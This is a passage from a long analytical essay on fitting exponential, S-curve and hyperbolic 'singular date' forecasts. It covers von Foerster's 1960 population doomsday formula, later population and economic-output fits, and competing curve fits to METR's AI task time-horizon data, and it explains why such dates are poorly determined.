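Modis accepts that S-curves can follow one another, with a slow period between them, and he expects the whole series to form a larger S-curve that also levels off. He may well be right, but a forecaster then needs to know the ceiling of the larger curve, and has seen even less of that curve than of the current one. So Modis gives good reasons to think that growth ends, but no reliable way to tell when or at what level.

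### Why singular dates are poorly determined

A hyperbola has a similar problem with its date. The general formula for hyperbolic growth can be rewritten as

x(t) = C/(D − t)^m

where D is the singular date, C sets the scale and m is 1/k in the earlier notation. The percentage growth rate, r, is m/(D − t). If r is all you can measure, you can put D as far away as you like and raise m to compensate. To find D, you also need r′, the speed at which the growth rate is itself rising, which is m/(D − t)². Dividing one by the other removes m:

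years left = r/r′

Suppose a quantity grows by 2% a year and its growth rate rises by 0.02 percentage points a year. The singular date is then 100 years away. If the rise is 0.01 points, the date is 200 years away, and if it is 0.03 points, 67 years away. If the growth rate isn't rising, there is no singular date. Few historical records are good enough to tell these cases apart.

Johansen and Sornette (2001) had this problem in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* when they fitted such curves to world population, world economic output and six stock market indices. They call the direct fits "highly degenerate" because many different solutions had typical errors within a few per cent of each other.

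They addressed this by choosing the date, D, first. They then plotted the logarithm of the data against the logarithm of D − t, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line whose slope gives the exponent. For world population, they made this plot with D set to 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three plots captured the acceleration, but the later dates fitted recent data better and early data worse.

Johansen and Sornette published exponents only for the stock indices, using dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060. The exponent m was 0.68, 0.77 and 0.86 for the Dow Jones index, and 1.10, 1.25 and 1.40 for the S&P index. It rises with the date, as expected from the algebra. They fitted the logarithm of each index, and the growth rate of that logarithm in the mid-1960s is practically the same on all three Dow curves. Fixing the date produces a unique exponent, but the date is then an assumption that the data can't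 confirm.

When Johansen and Sornette let the fit choose the date, it gave 2078 for population. To narrow this down, they added waves that get shorter as the singular date approaches. That reduced the typical error by a factor of almost four and gave a best date of 2056, with a second solution at 2079. But the formula with waves has seven adjustable constants, and the longest population series has only 19 points. They also refitted it to data that ended earlier:

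| Last year of data | Best-fitting date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Johansen and Sornette treat the first row as an outlier and settle on 2052, give or take ten years. But as nearly 30 years of data were added, the estimated date moved 28 years later, so the singularity remained about as far away as before. They interpret the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as friction near the critical point, a sign that the transition has begun. Both acceleration and deceleration would then support the theory, so neither can test the date.

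Their Dow forecast is easier to check. The two best fits have almost identical errors, but one puts the singular date in 2053 and the other in 2046. The first fit implied that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in late 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024, and it began 2026 below 50,000. Johansen and Sornette had warned that extrapolations close to the singularity were unreliable, but the index had already fallen behind the forecast more than 30 years before 2053.

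Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, conclude that it is "almost impossible" to estimate a reliable date for a singularity. They illustrate this with Charlemagne and Napoleon, but they did not refit the data available to either man. The example comes from *Doomsday*, in which Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) made an early fit to world population. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date given by their fit to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Bellina and colleagues misread these margins of error as the time left until the predicted date.

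Bellina and colleagues' own refits are better evidence. For Modis's milestones, they get a singular date of 2058, give or take 18 years, whereas Korotayev got 2029. Most of the difference seems to come from a dating error. Modis counted years back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues treat the same numbers as years before 2020, which moves every event and the singular date 20 years later. Without the error, they would have got about 2038.

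Even the corrected date depends heavily on the length of one gap between milestones. They anchor the curve at the milestone for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, which came 45 years before the one for the internet. If that gap were 30 years, the singular date would be about 29 years earlier. For Panov's series, where the calendar is right, they get 2016, give or take three years, compared with 2027 in earlier work. 2016 had already passed when they wrote, and they explain that the result depends strongly on where the dataset ends.

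One fit to world population since the year 1000 gives a date of 2084, with a stated error of 0.6 years. This is 28 years later than the best date from Johansen and Sornette's formula with waves. The stated error can only describe how precisely the data determine the date, assuming the chosen curve is exactly right.

### Two fits to AI data

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* shows how a finite date can come out of data that mostly don't contain one. The blog post, which is partly a joke, uses five series:

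- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys
- the time between releases of leading models
- the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot
- the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in the past year

For each series, the blogger tried a range of possible dates for the singularity and looked for one that fitted better than the dates on either side. Only the count of papers had such a date, a Tuesday in 2034. For the other four series, and for all five fitted together, the best date was at the edge of the range.

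The blogger then let only the series with a peak determine the date. This guarantees a finite date whenever at least one series bends upwards. Suppose all five were really straight lines with independent noise. Each would bend upwards by chance about half the time, and even a slight bend gives a best-fitting date, though often a very distant one. At least one of the five would bend upwards with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

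The bend in the paper count may well be real, but it doesn't have to be hyperbolic. The post compares hyperbolas only with straight lines, and an ordinary exponential also bends upwards. Suppose you match the post's type of hyperbola to the slope and curvature of an exponential with growth rate a. The ratio of curvature to slope is a for the exponential and 2/(D − t) for the hyperbola, so

D − t = 2/a, or about 2.9 doubling times

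An exponential therefore produces a singular date about three doublings after you match the curves. If you match them again later, the date moves later by the same amount. A paper count that doubled at regular intervals, or was still early in an S-curve, would pass the post's test.

In the post's sensitivity check, removing the paper count pushes the date to the edge of the search range, while removing any other series changes nothing. Copilot's series has only two points, so a hyperbola can fit it perfectly whatever the date. A reader found three wrong MMLU scores, and correcting them left the date the same to the millisecond, because MMLU had never influenced it. The blogger also admits that the paper count, the only series that yields a date, measures human excitement about AI rather than what AI can do.

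Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, reach the opposite conclusion. They model AI as a series of waves, each following its own S-curve, and add the curves together. Their main data are the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The fitted model has three waves. The latest grows fastest in about 2024 and levels off between 2035 and 2040, unless a fundamental innovation intervenes.

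Each wave has a ceiling, a midpoint and a speed, so a model with three waves has nine parameters. Jin and colleagues use the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to judge whether the better fit justifies that many. The AIC adds a penalty of 2 per parameter to a measure of error. Lower values are better, but a difference of less than about 2 gives little reason to prefer one model over another.

| Model | AIC for all systems |
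|---|---|
| Sum of S-curves | 168.55 |
| Power law with waves | 168.88 |
| Single S-curve | 371.08 |
| Exponential | 443.68 |

Even after the penalty, the sum of S-curves scores much better than the exponential and the single S-curve. But it scores about the same as the power law with waves, the type of formula Johansen and Sornette used, which has a singular date. The same data therefore support a levelling-off and a singularity about equally well.

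The comparison favours the sum of S-curves more clearly for academic systems, and somewhat for industry. For collaborations between academia and industry, Jin and colleagues report a larger error for the power law with waves than for the single S-curve, but a much better AIC. This is impossible under their formulas with 60 data points, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The AIC also treats errors in different years as independent, but in a cumulative count each year's total includes all the earlier ones. This probably makes the differences between models look more decisive than they are.

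Their parameters also show how poorly data can determine a ceiling. In 2023, the last year of the data, their separate curves for academia, industry and collaborations add up to about 768 systems, less than half a per cent below the 771 given by their curve for the total. But the ceilings of the three separate curves add up to about 1,255, while the ceiling for the total is about 1,744, almost 40% higher.

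As further tests, Jin and colleagues fitted S-curves to other series, such as AI papers, internet users and the number of transistors in graphics chips. They call this cross-validation, but they did not hide any years from the model and then try to predict them. Agreement between these fits is weak evidence, because an S-curve always has a ceiling. The model also can't predict a wave that hasn't started. In 2005, a fit to the first two waves would have given a ceiling of roughly 80 systems, about a tenth of the number reached by 2023.

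### Checks for a singular date

Someone who proposes a singular date could run four checks before asking others to believe it.

1. **The date stays put as data are added.** Fit the curve to data ending in each successive year and record the date each time. If the singularity is real, the estimates should settle around one date. If the date moves later by about a year for every year of new data, the fit is probably tracking an exponential, or growth that has started to slow. Johansen and Sornette's population date fails this check.

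2. **The hyperbola beats simpler curves on unseen data.** Choose the series in advance, hide perhaps the last third of each, and forecast it with an exponential, an S-curve and a hyperbola. Compare the errors on a logarithmic scale, so that the largest values don't decide the result. Beating only a straight line is not enough, since an exponential can do that too.

3. **The date survives a change of error measure.** Ordinary least squares gives most weight to the latest and largest values. Fitting logarithms treats equal percentage errors alike, while fitting reciprocals, as Bellina and colleagues did for population, gives most weight to the earliest and smallest values. If these methods give dates decades apart, the choice of method is deciding the date.

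4. **The date survives a change of starting year.** Old estimates are usually the least reliable, so a date shouldn't depend on them. Johansen and Sornette's result does well here. When they dropped the first one, two or three points, so that the data began in 1000, 1250 or 1500, the date stayed between 2053 and 2059.

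## The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In November 1960, *Science* published a formula under which the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Its lead author was the physicist and cybernetics pioneer Heinz von Foerster. The date has now passed. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the population at about 8.3 billion a month beforehand.

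The formula also gives a population for every earlier year, so anyone can check when it failed and whether there were warning signs. For more than thirty years it seemed to work well.

### A formula based on cooperation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows population growth, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. That assumption produces an S-curve, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans might be different because they can communicate, which lets them form "coalitions" against natural hazards instead of just competing with each other. A larger population could form more effective coalitions, which would raise its percentage growth rate.

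To test the idea, they made the growth rate proportional to a power of the population, N, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. They got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the growth rate is almost proportional to the population. Under the formula, a population of one billion grows by about 0.5% a year, and a population of four billion by about 2.1%. Each doubling takes about half of the time remaining until the singular date.

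The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, and the paper gives the singular date an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way, which is far too much to identify a particular day. According to a *Science* news report quoted at length in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster searched the middle of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the 13th that was also his birthday.

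Von Foerster and colleagues thought that technology would keep feeding people for at least three more generations, so our descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Even under the formula, the squeezing would come very late. A year before the singular date, the population would be 179 billion, and the world's land would be about as crowded on average as Bangladesh is today. The density would reach one person per square metre only about 11 hours before that date.

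### How seriously the authors meant it

In one of its several jokes, the paper extends the curve backwards to find a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. It also argues that, since few people want shorter lives, humanity needs a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

For *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern searched von Foerster's archive for clues to his intentions. MacEachern notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and kept a straight face in public. An early plan had people "choke" to death instead. When *Science* sent von Foerster a letter about the article, he wrote a withering reply, then hurriedly revised it after learning that the letter was a joke.

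Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) that von Foerster wanted to make fun of models that assume the future will behave like the past, and to urge people to act on population growth. This seems plausible, though it relies on Rocha's memory of the conversation. The forecast in the subtitle of von Foerster's paper is conditional, with the population approaching infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the last two millennia. Although the exact day was clearly a joke, the hypothesis that larger populations grow faster was serious.

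Many readers took the forecast at face value. *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (The Week, 2026) mentions a chemical industry witness who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 that farmers would need pesticides to feed the coming population explosion. In a 1971 abortion case at the US Supreme Court, someone cited the paper as proof that the government had no compelling reason to favour population growth.

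### Ahead of schedule until the 1990s

Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to attack the paper. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), a reprint of another article by MacEachern, reports that the critics called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and that the authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusions in reply. In 1962, the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

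One objection was that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. That's true, but the formula's doubling time doesn't fall to nine months until about a year and a half before the singular date. Critics could have set a tighter limit of about 4% growth a year, which even the fastest-growing countries of the twentieth century rarely exceeded without immigration. The formula predicts that rate for the whole world by 2002, so it was almost certain to fail by the early 2000s. But the 4% limit was no reason to expect a failure in the 1970s or 1980s.

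The table compares the formula's predictions with rounded United Nations estimates. The third column shows what the population would have been if it had kept growing from its 1960 level at about 1.9% a year, its average rate in the 1950s according to current estimates.

| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Constant 1.9% growth (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
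| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 9.4 | 7.9 |

In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and found that the population was ahead of the formula. Stuart Umpleby, a systems scientist, found the same in 1987 in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which he lists in *Papers on World Population*. Willms wrote in the abstract of a talk, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the singular date. MacEachern says it began to fall behind in about 1993; by the UN's current estimates, it did so in about 1995. Dorn was right that the forecast would fail, but the population took more than thirty years to fall behind it.

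The forecast's failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate than in the population's size. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts the peak growth rate at about 2.3% in 1963, when the formula's rate was about 1.5%. By 1975 the two were nearly equal, at about 1.9%. After that, the formula's rate kept rising while the actual rate fell. The population was about 13% above the formula in 1975 and 6% above it in 1990, so the gap had been shrinking for about twenty years before the population fell below the formula. This may explain why Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Doch kein Weltuntergang am 13. November 2026*, a German radio report, says that the trend held only until 1975. Umpleby was right in 1987 about the size of the population, but by then its growth rate had been below the formula's for more than a decade.

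The forecast's apparent success was also weak evidence for a hyperbola. An exponential with the 1950s growth rate was closer to the UN estimates at every date in the table. The population less than doubled between 1960 and 1990, which is too little growth to tell a hyperbola from an exponential. The good forecasts for 1975 and 1990 supported the prediction that the population would keep growing fast, but did little to support the unlimited acceleration that the 2026 date depends on.

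The economist Javier Birchenall is more impressed by the formula's record. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), his October 2026 essay for *Science* says that hyperbolic growth consistently predicted population better than conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Over a longer period, the conventional method did better. A UN projection from the late 1950s gave about 6.3 billion people for 2000, much closer to the real figure than the formula's 6.9 billion.

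### How the feedback worked, and how it broke

The economist Michael Kremer worked out a more definite version of the cooperation idea in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Suppose that each person has a small chance of inventing something useful, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology then improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. Suppose also that better technology lets the land support more people, and that the population soon grows to the new limit. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size:

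dN/dt = a·N²

This is hyperbolic growth with a cause behind it. More people produce more ideas, which support more people, who produce more ideas still.

Kremer's most interesting evidence is a comparison of isolated regions rather than a fitted curve. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from the Old World and from each other. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions make a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. But the ranking matches Kremer's theory, and it doesn't depend on guesses about Stone Age populations.

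The feedback requires better technology to lead to more people. In the twentieth century new ideas kept coming, but they no longer made the population grow faster, as richer and healthier people began to have fewer children. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026), a report by Czech public television, gives the usual reasons: family planning, women's education, contraception, the cost of raising children in cities, and lower child mortality, which meant parents needed fewer births to be confident that some children would survive. By 2022, according to the UN's population agency, UNFPA, two-thirds of people lived in places where fertility was below 2.1 births per woman, roughly the level that keeps a population stable in the long run. Kremer's model allows for this change in fertility, because in it population growth falls as incomes rise once people are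 rich enough.

Von Foerster's proposed remedy has more or less happened, since MacEachern says the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. In most countries, families chose to have fewer children, but China tried something like a peoplo-stat. In the late 1970s, the missile scientist Song Jian borrowed equations from control theory and projected that China would have more than four billion people by 2080. Pielke, in *What Demographic Prediction Can and Cannot Achieve*, says these projections drove the one-child policy, and that the model's target was an "optimal" population of 700 million. Pielke and his colleagues ran the model 256 times with different inputs, and nearly every run produced 700 million because the model's design had largely fixed the answer.

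### Yakovenko's curve with a peak

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the population record using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth was hyperbolic only between about 1700 and 2000, and the curve fitted to that period reaches infinity in 2030. Before 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential and so slow that the population took about 2,800 years to grow by a factor of 2.7. Growth then gradually became faster than exponential until about 1700, when the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled.

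To explain how growth could change from exponential to hyperbolic, he uses a feedback much like Kremer's. Let F stand for everything that helps a population grow, such as knowledge and infrastructure. The population's growth rate is proportional to F, and the growth rate of F is proportional to the population. Combining the two equations gives

growth rate = 1/T + N/C

where T and C are constants. While the population is small, the first term dominates and growth is almost exponential. When it is large, the second term dominates and growth is almost hyperbolic. The same equation describes the years before and after 1700, but only with different constants. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. This fits his explanation, but the two could rise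 together even if fossil fuels were only part of the cause.

The change of constants greatly changes the date. Yakovenko's curve for the years before 1700 has a singular date of 3130 and would give only about 0.8 billion people today. The 1960 paper claimed that Elizabeth I of England, who died in 1603, could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's fit, a forecaster with a good record of the population up to her time would have missed the date fitted to later data by about 1,100 years, because that record contained no sign of the Industrial Revolution.

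After 2000, the data leave the hyperbola. On a plot of 1/N against time, the points bend away from the straight line before it reaches zero. Yakovenko describes the bend with

1/N = √((2030 − t)² + 32²)/C

The 32 hardly matters far from 2030, where the curve is practically a hyperbola. Close to 2030, it keeps 1/N above zero, so the population reaches a peak instead of going to infinity. In his full fit, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to about 5.8 billion by 2062.

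This forecast already looks likely to fail. The population has probably passed 8.23 billion, even on the slightly lower World Bank figures that Yakovenko used, and is still growing by about 0.85% a year, more than twice the 0.4% that his formula gives for 2026. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In his favour, the UN has been revising its projected peak to be earlier and lower. Crooked Timber's *Occasional Paper* (2024) points out that in 2019 the UN expected a peak of about 10.9 billion just before 2100.

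The year 2030 comes largely from the shape of curve that Yakovenko chose. He says that singular dates of 2040 or 2050 fit the data up to 2000 quite well, but that his formula for the bend then can't match the later data, though a different formula might. His curve also falls after the peak as fast as it rose, and he gives no demographic reason for that. Pielke and his colleagues found that population forecasts in general also depend heavily on the kind of model used. Forecasts for 2075 varied by tens of billions of people, and the choice of model accounted for nearly all of the variation.

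Choosing a later singular date does not fix the original forecast either. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post on the Lithuanian physics blog Mokslas plius, suggests that a date of about 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also gives a reasonable fit. But on any hyperbola the growth rate keeps rising until the singular date, and the actual growth rate of the world's population has been falling since the 1960s.

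### World output and the weakness of ancient data

Some forecasters switched from population to economic output, which might keep accelerating even if people have fewer children. The best-known attempt is David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took an equation for hyperbolic growth and added random shocks to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. He fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The model gives probabilities for a range of dates rather than a single date, with a 50% chance that output becomes infinite by about 2047.

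Roodman took the infinite output in his model as a sign that the economy might be unstable over the long run, not as something he expected to happen. The random shocks improve on the 1960 formula because they show how far history could stray from the curve by chance. But the model treats shocks in different periods as independent, and the real ones seem to come in runs. Output grew faster than the model implied through much of the Industrial Revolution, and more slowly for several decades before 2020. The model can only treat a run of slow decades as bad luck, but it could also mean that the feedback has weakened, as it did for population.

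Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the figures for ancient times are too unreliable to support a growth law. Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BCE, let alone its output, and many of the estimates are little better than guesses. Garfinkel also found that the evidence for steady acceleration is much weaker without the last few centuries. Growth could just as well have been roughly exponential for a few long periods, with a faster rate after the spread of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution. In that case, a hyperbola would smooth over these separate jumps, and the date at which it reaches infinity could not be used to predict whether or when another jump will come.

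The population fits partly support Garfinkel's objection. Yakovenko needs a new set of constants after 1700, and Birchenall finds another break much earlier. He writes that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected the population to reach its present size by the year 1000. Yakovenko's curve runs smoothly through that period, so the two disagree about when the pace changed.

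### What people said when the date arrived

Birchenall's essay, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, came out five weeks before the forecast date. He calls the formula's failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". He thinks the mathematics was sound, but that it was a mistake to treat the conditions of one period as permanent features of human population growth.

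He ends with a mock forecast that the planet would be empty by Tuesday, 5 May 3108 if the whole world lost people at Japan's rate of 0.77% a year. Nautilus doesn't explain the calculation, but a constant loss at that rate would still leave about two million people on that day, so he must have added some other assumption.

In *Popular Science*, DeGeurin called the 1960 estimate "dead wrong" and noted that many demographers now worry about falling birth rates instead. Ars Technica marked the day with an article, which UA.News summarises in *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). The summary makes the common mistake of saying that von Foerster expected exponential growth to continue. His forecast was unusual because it had the population becoming infinite. Exponential growth at the 1950s rate would have given about 10.6 billion people in 2026, which is finite,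 though over a quarter more than the actual number.

The Complexity Science Hub in Vienna held its *Doomsday Conference* on 12 and 13 November to discuss the "sense and nonsense" of such predictions. Rocha had already complained that Birchenall missed the joke. He thinks von Foerster's larger point was that past data can't predict a system that adapts and regulates itself, so the forecast's failure supports the argument behind it. The falling birth rate fits that reading well. But the 1960 paper also said that population control would be "extraordinarily difficult" to establish, and it didn't predict that growth would start to slow within about three years without any global control mechanism.

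## Three curves fitted to the length of tasks AI can do

In 2025 and 2026, forecasters fitted an exponential, an S-curve and a hyperbola to the same short data series on the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. A forecast about AI can fail within weeks, whereas the world's population took more than thirty years to fall behind von Foerster's formula. Results from the next few AI models ruled out some of the fits but were not enough to choose among the rest.

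The series comes from METR, a research non-profit. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires people with about five years of relevant experience to attempt timed tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where no reliable time exists. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or fail.

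Longer tasks are usually harder for AI too, so the success rate falls as the length, t, increases. METR fits a falling curve to the results of each AI model, using a formula given in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). It can be written as

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths, not growth over time. METR then plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and draws a straight line through the leading models. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

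A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which an AI system usually finishes much faster. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the human times are those of newcomers to a project, who are slower than people who know it well. The horizon therefore doesn't show that the system can do half of everything people do in two hours. The 50% success rate is an average, and success varies from task to task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours at the time, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

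### The exponential and its doubling time

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The doubling times below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last column converts the new ones to annual growth.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
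| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of starting year. The leading model in that table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 320 minutes when it came out in late November 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, which is about five doublings longer. AI would reach month-long tasks in February 2027 if the trend since 2024 continues, or in July 2028 if progress follows the trend since 2019.

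The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the new suite, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepened the trend without any change in the models. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the suite now measures a slightly different trend.

A hyperbola would produce doubling times that shrink as the window moves later, but so would a single switch from a slow exponential to a faster one. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* favours something like the second explanation. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power and can no longer expand so quickly.

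Later data give some support to a steady exponential. Poleg's *Old/New* reports METR's fitted doubling times for 26 models released up to April 2026 as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, where the second figure had been 131 days in January. Adding new models should have lengthened that figure if growth were levelling off, and noticeably shortened it if a singular date were close. But this is only a few months of extra data, and METR changed its method in between. In March it removed a mistaken penalty from its software that had kept the fitted success curves too shallow. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

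METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the task lengths of models released up to March 2025, but an exponential fitted much better than either. It considers an S-curve a poor choice because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so small differences in the data could produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### An S-curve with a ceiling of about three hours

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. If that were right, growth in AI's time horizon would already be slowing.

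The mean squared error was 27 for Ge and colleagues' S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. The unit seems to be minutes squared, which would make the typical misses about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues warn that the two numbers are not comparable. They fitted their S-curve to minimise errors in minutes and then measured its errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Early models have little effect on an error measured in minutes. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, so a curve could be wrong about it by a factor of ten and add almost nothing to its total error.

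Ge and colleagues' table also shows how much the fitting method matters. They tried a formula that combines two exponentials and can match METR's single exponential as closely as you like, so it should fit at least as well. But its error was 2,875, more than eight times the single exponential's. They had fitted the formula to passes and failures on individual tasks but measured its error on the horizons.

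The S-curve's ceiling is easier to test than its error. The ceiling is twice the curve's level at its inflection point, 6 June 2025. The leading models released just before and after that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on METR's old tasks, so the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed the ceiling when METR added it to its chart on 19 December 2025, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks, but it isn't among the 15 models in the preprint, which is dated 9 February 2026. Its horizon was very uncertain, with a range that started at 110 minutes. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. After the March correction, its horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, more than three times the ceiling. Leaving out the public tasks, which a model might have seen in training, cuts this to 7 hours 11 minutes, still about twice the ceiling.

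Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ranks this fit first in a mock hall of fame for S-curves that people saw too early. He uses Lindy's law, dating the current era of AI progress from 2019, to estimate a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, so he isn't neutral. But he is right about this S-curve, which failed almost immediately.

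Its failure doesn't rule out an S-curve with a higher ceiling, and Ge and colleagues had a second model that held up longer. They treated an AI system's capability as a product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches the system to work through a problem in steps. The first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026.

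Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and stops growing after the last one does. A record that looks like one exponential could therefore reflect separate inventions whose gains each level off. The trend would continue only as long as people kept finding new ones, and the record doesn't guarantee that they will.

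This second model gives nearly the same forecast as METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the chart as ending with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so the chart has no points from the only period that could have distinguished the two forecasts.

Growth up to that point was faster than the long-run exponential. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that the old trend implied a leading horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that her own forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. The increase from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 12 hours took less than three months, while the trend since 2019 implied more than seven.

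### A hyperbola with five singular dates

Soon after METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong argued for the opposite kind of curve, a hyperbola of the form C/(D − t)^m, which reaches infinity at the date D. With m = 1, its squared error was a third of the exponential's. Higher values of m fitted even better, but each gave a different date:

| m | Singular date | Horizon implied for February 2026 |
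|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | already infinite |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 33 hours |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 16 hours |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 13 hours |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 12 hours |

The fit kept improving until m reached about 40. Each step in m moves the date about six and a half months later, so m = 40 would put the singularity in about 2046. A hyperbola with such a large exponent and such a distant date is practically an exponential over the period of the data. The contributor stopped at m = 3 because similar exponents in physics are usually close to 1, and because he assumed that the singularity should come within a few months of AI managing month-long tasks. So the early dates came from these assumptions and not from the quality of the fit.

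The comparison between the hyperbola and the exponential was unfair in the same way as the one between the S-curve and METR's exponential. The LessWrong contributor who made it had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors on the horizons. Another contributor noticed this in the code and fitted both curves to the horizons. The exponential's total error was then 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with m = 2. When he fitted the hyperbola to the logarithms instead, it did far worse than the exponential. The first contributor acknowledged the mistake and added a correction to his post.

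The critic, who didn't claim to have settled the question, also tried two other curves. A double exponential looked almost identical to the exponential over the data and had a similar error, but it predicts much faster growth. An S-curve had a lower error than either, partly because it has an extra constant, and it predicts much slower growth.

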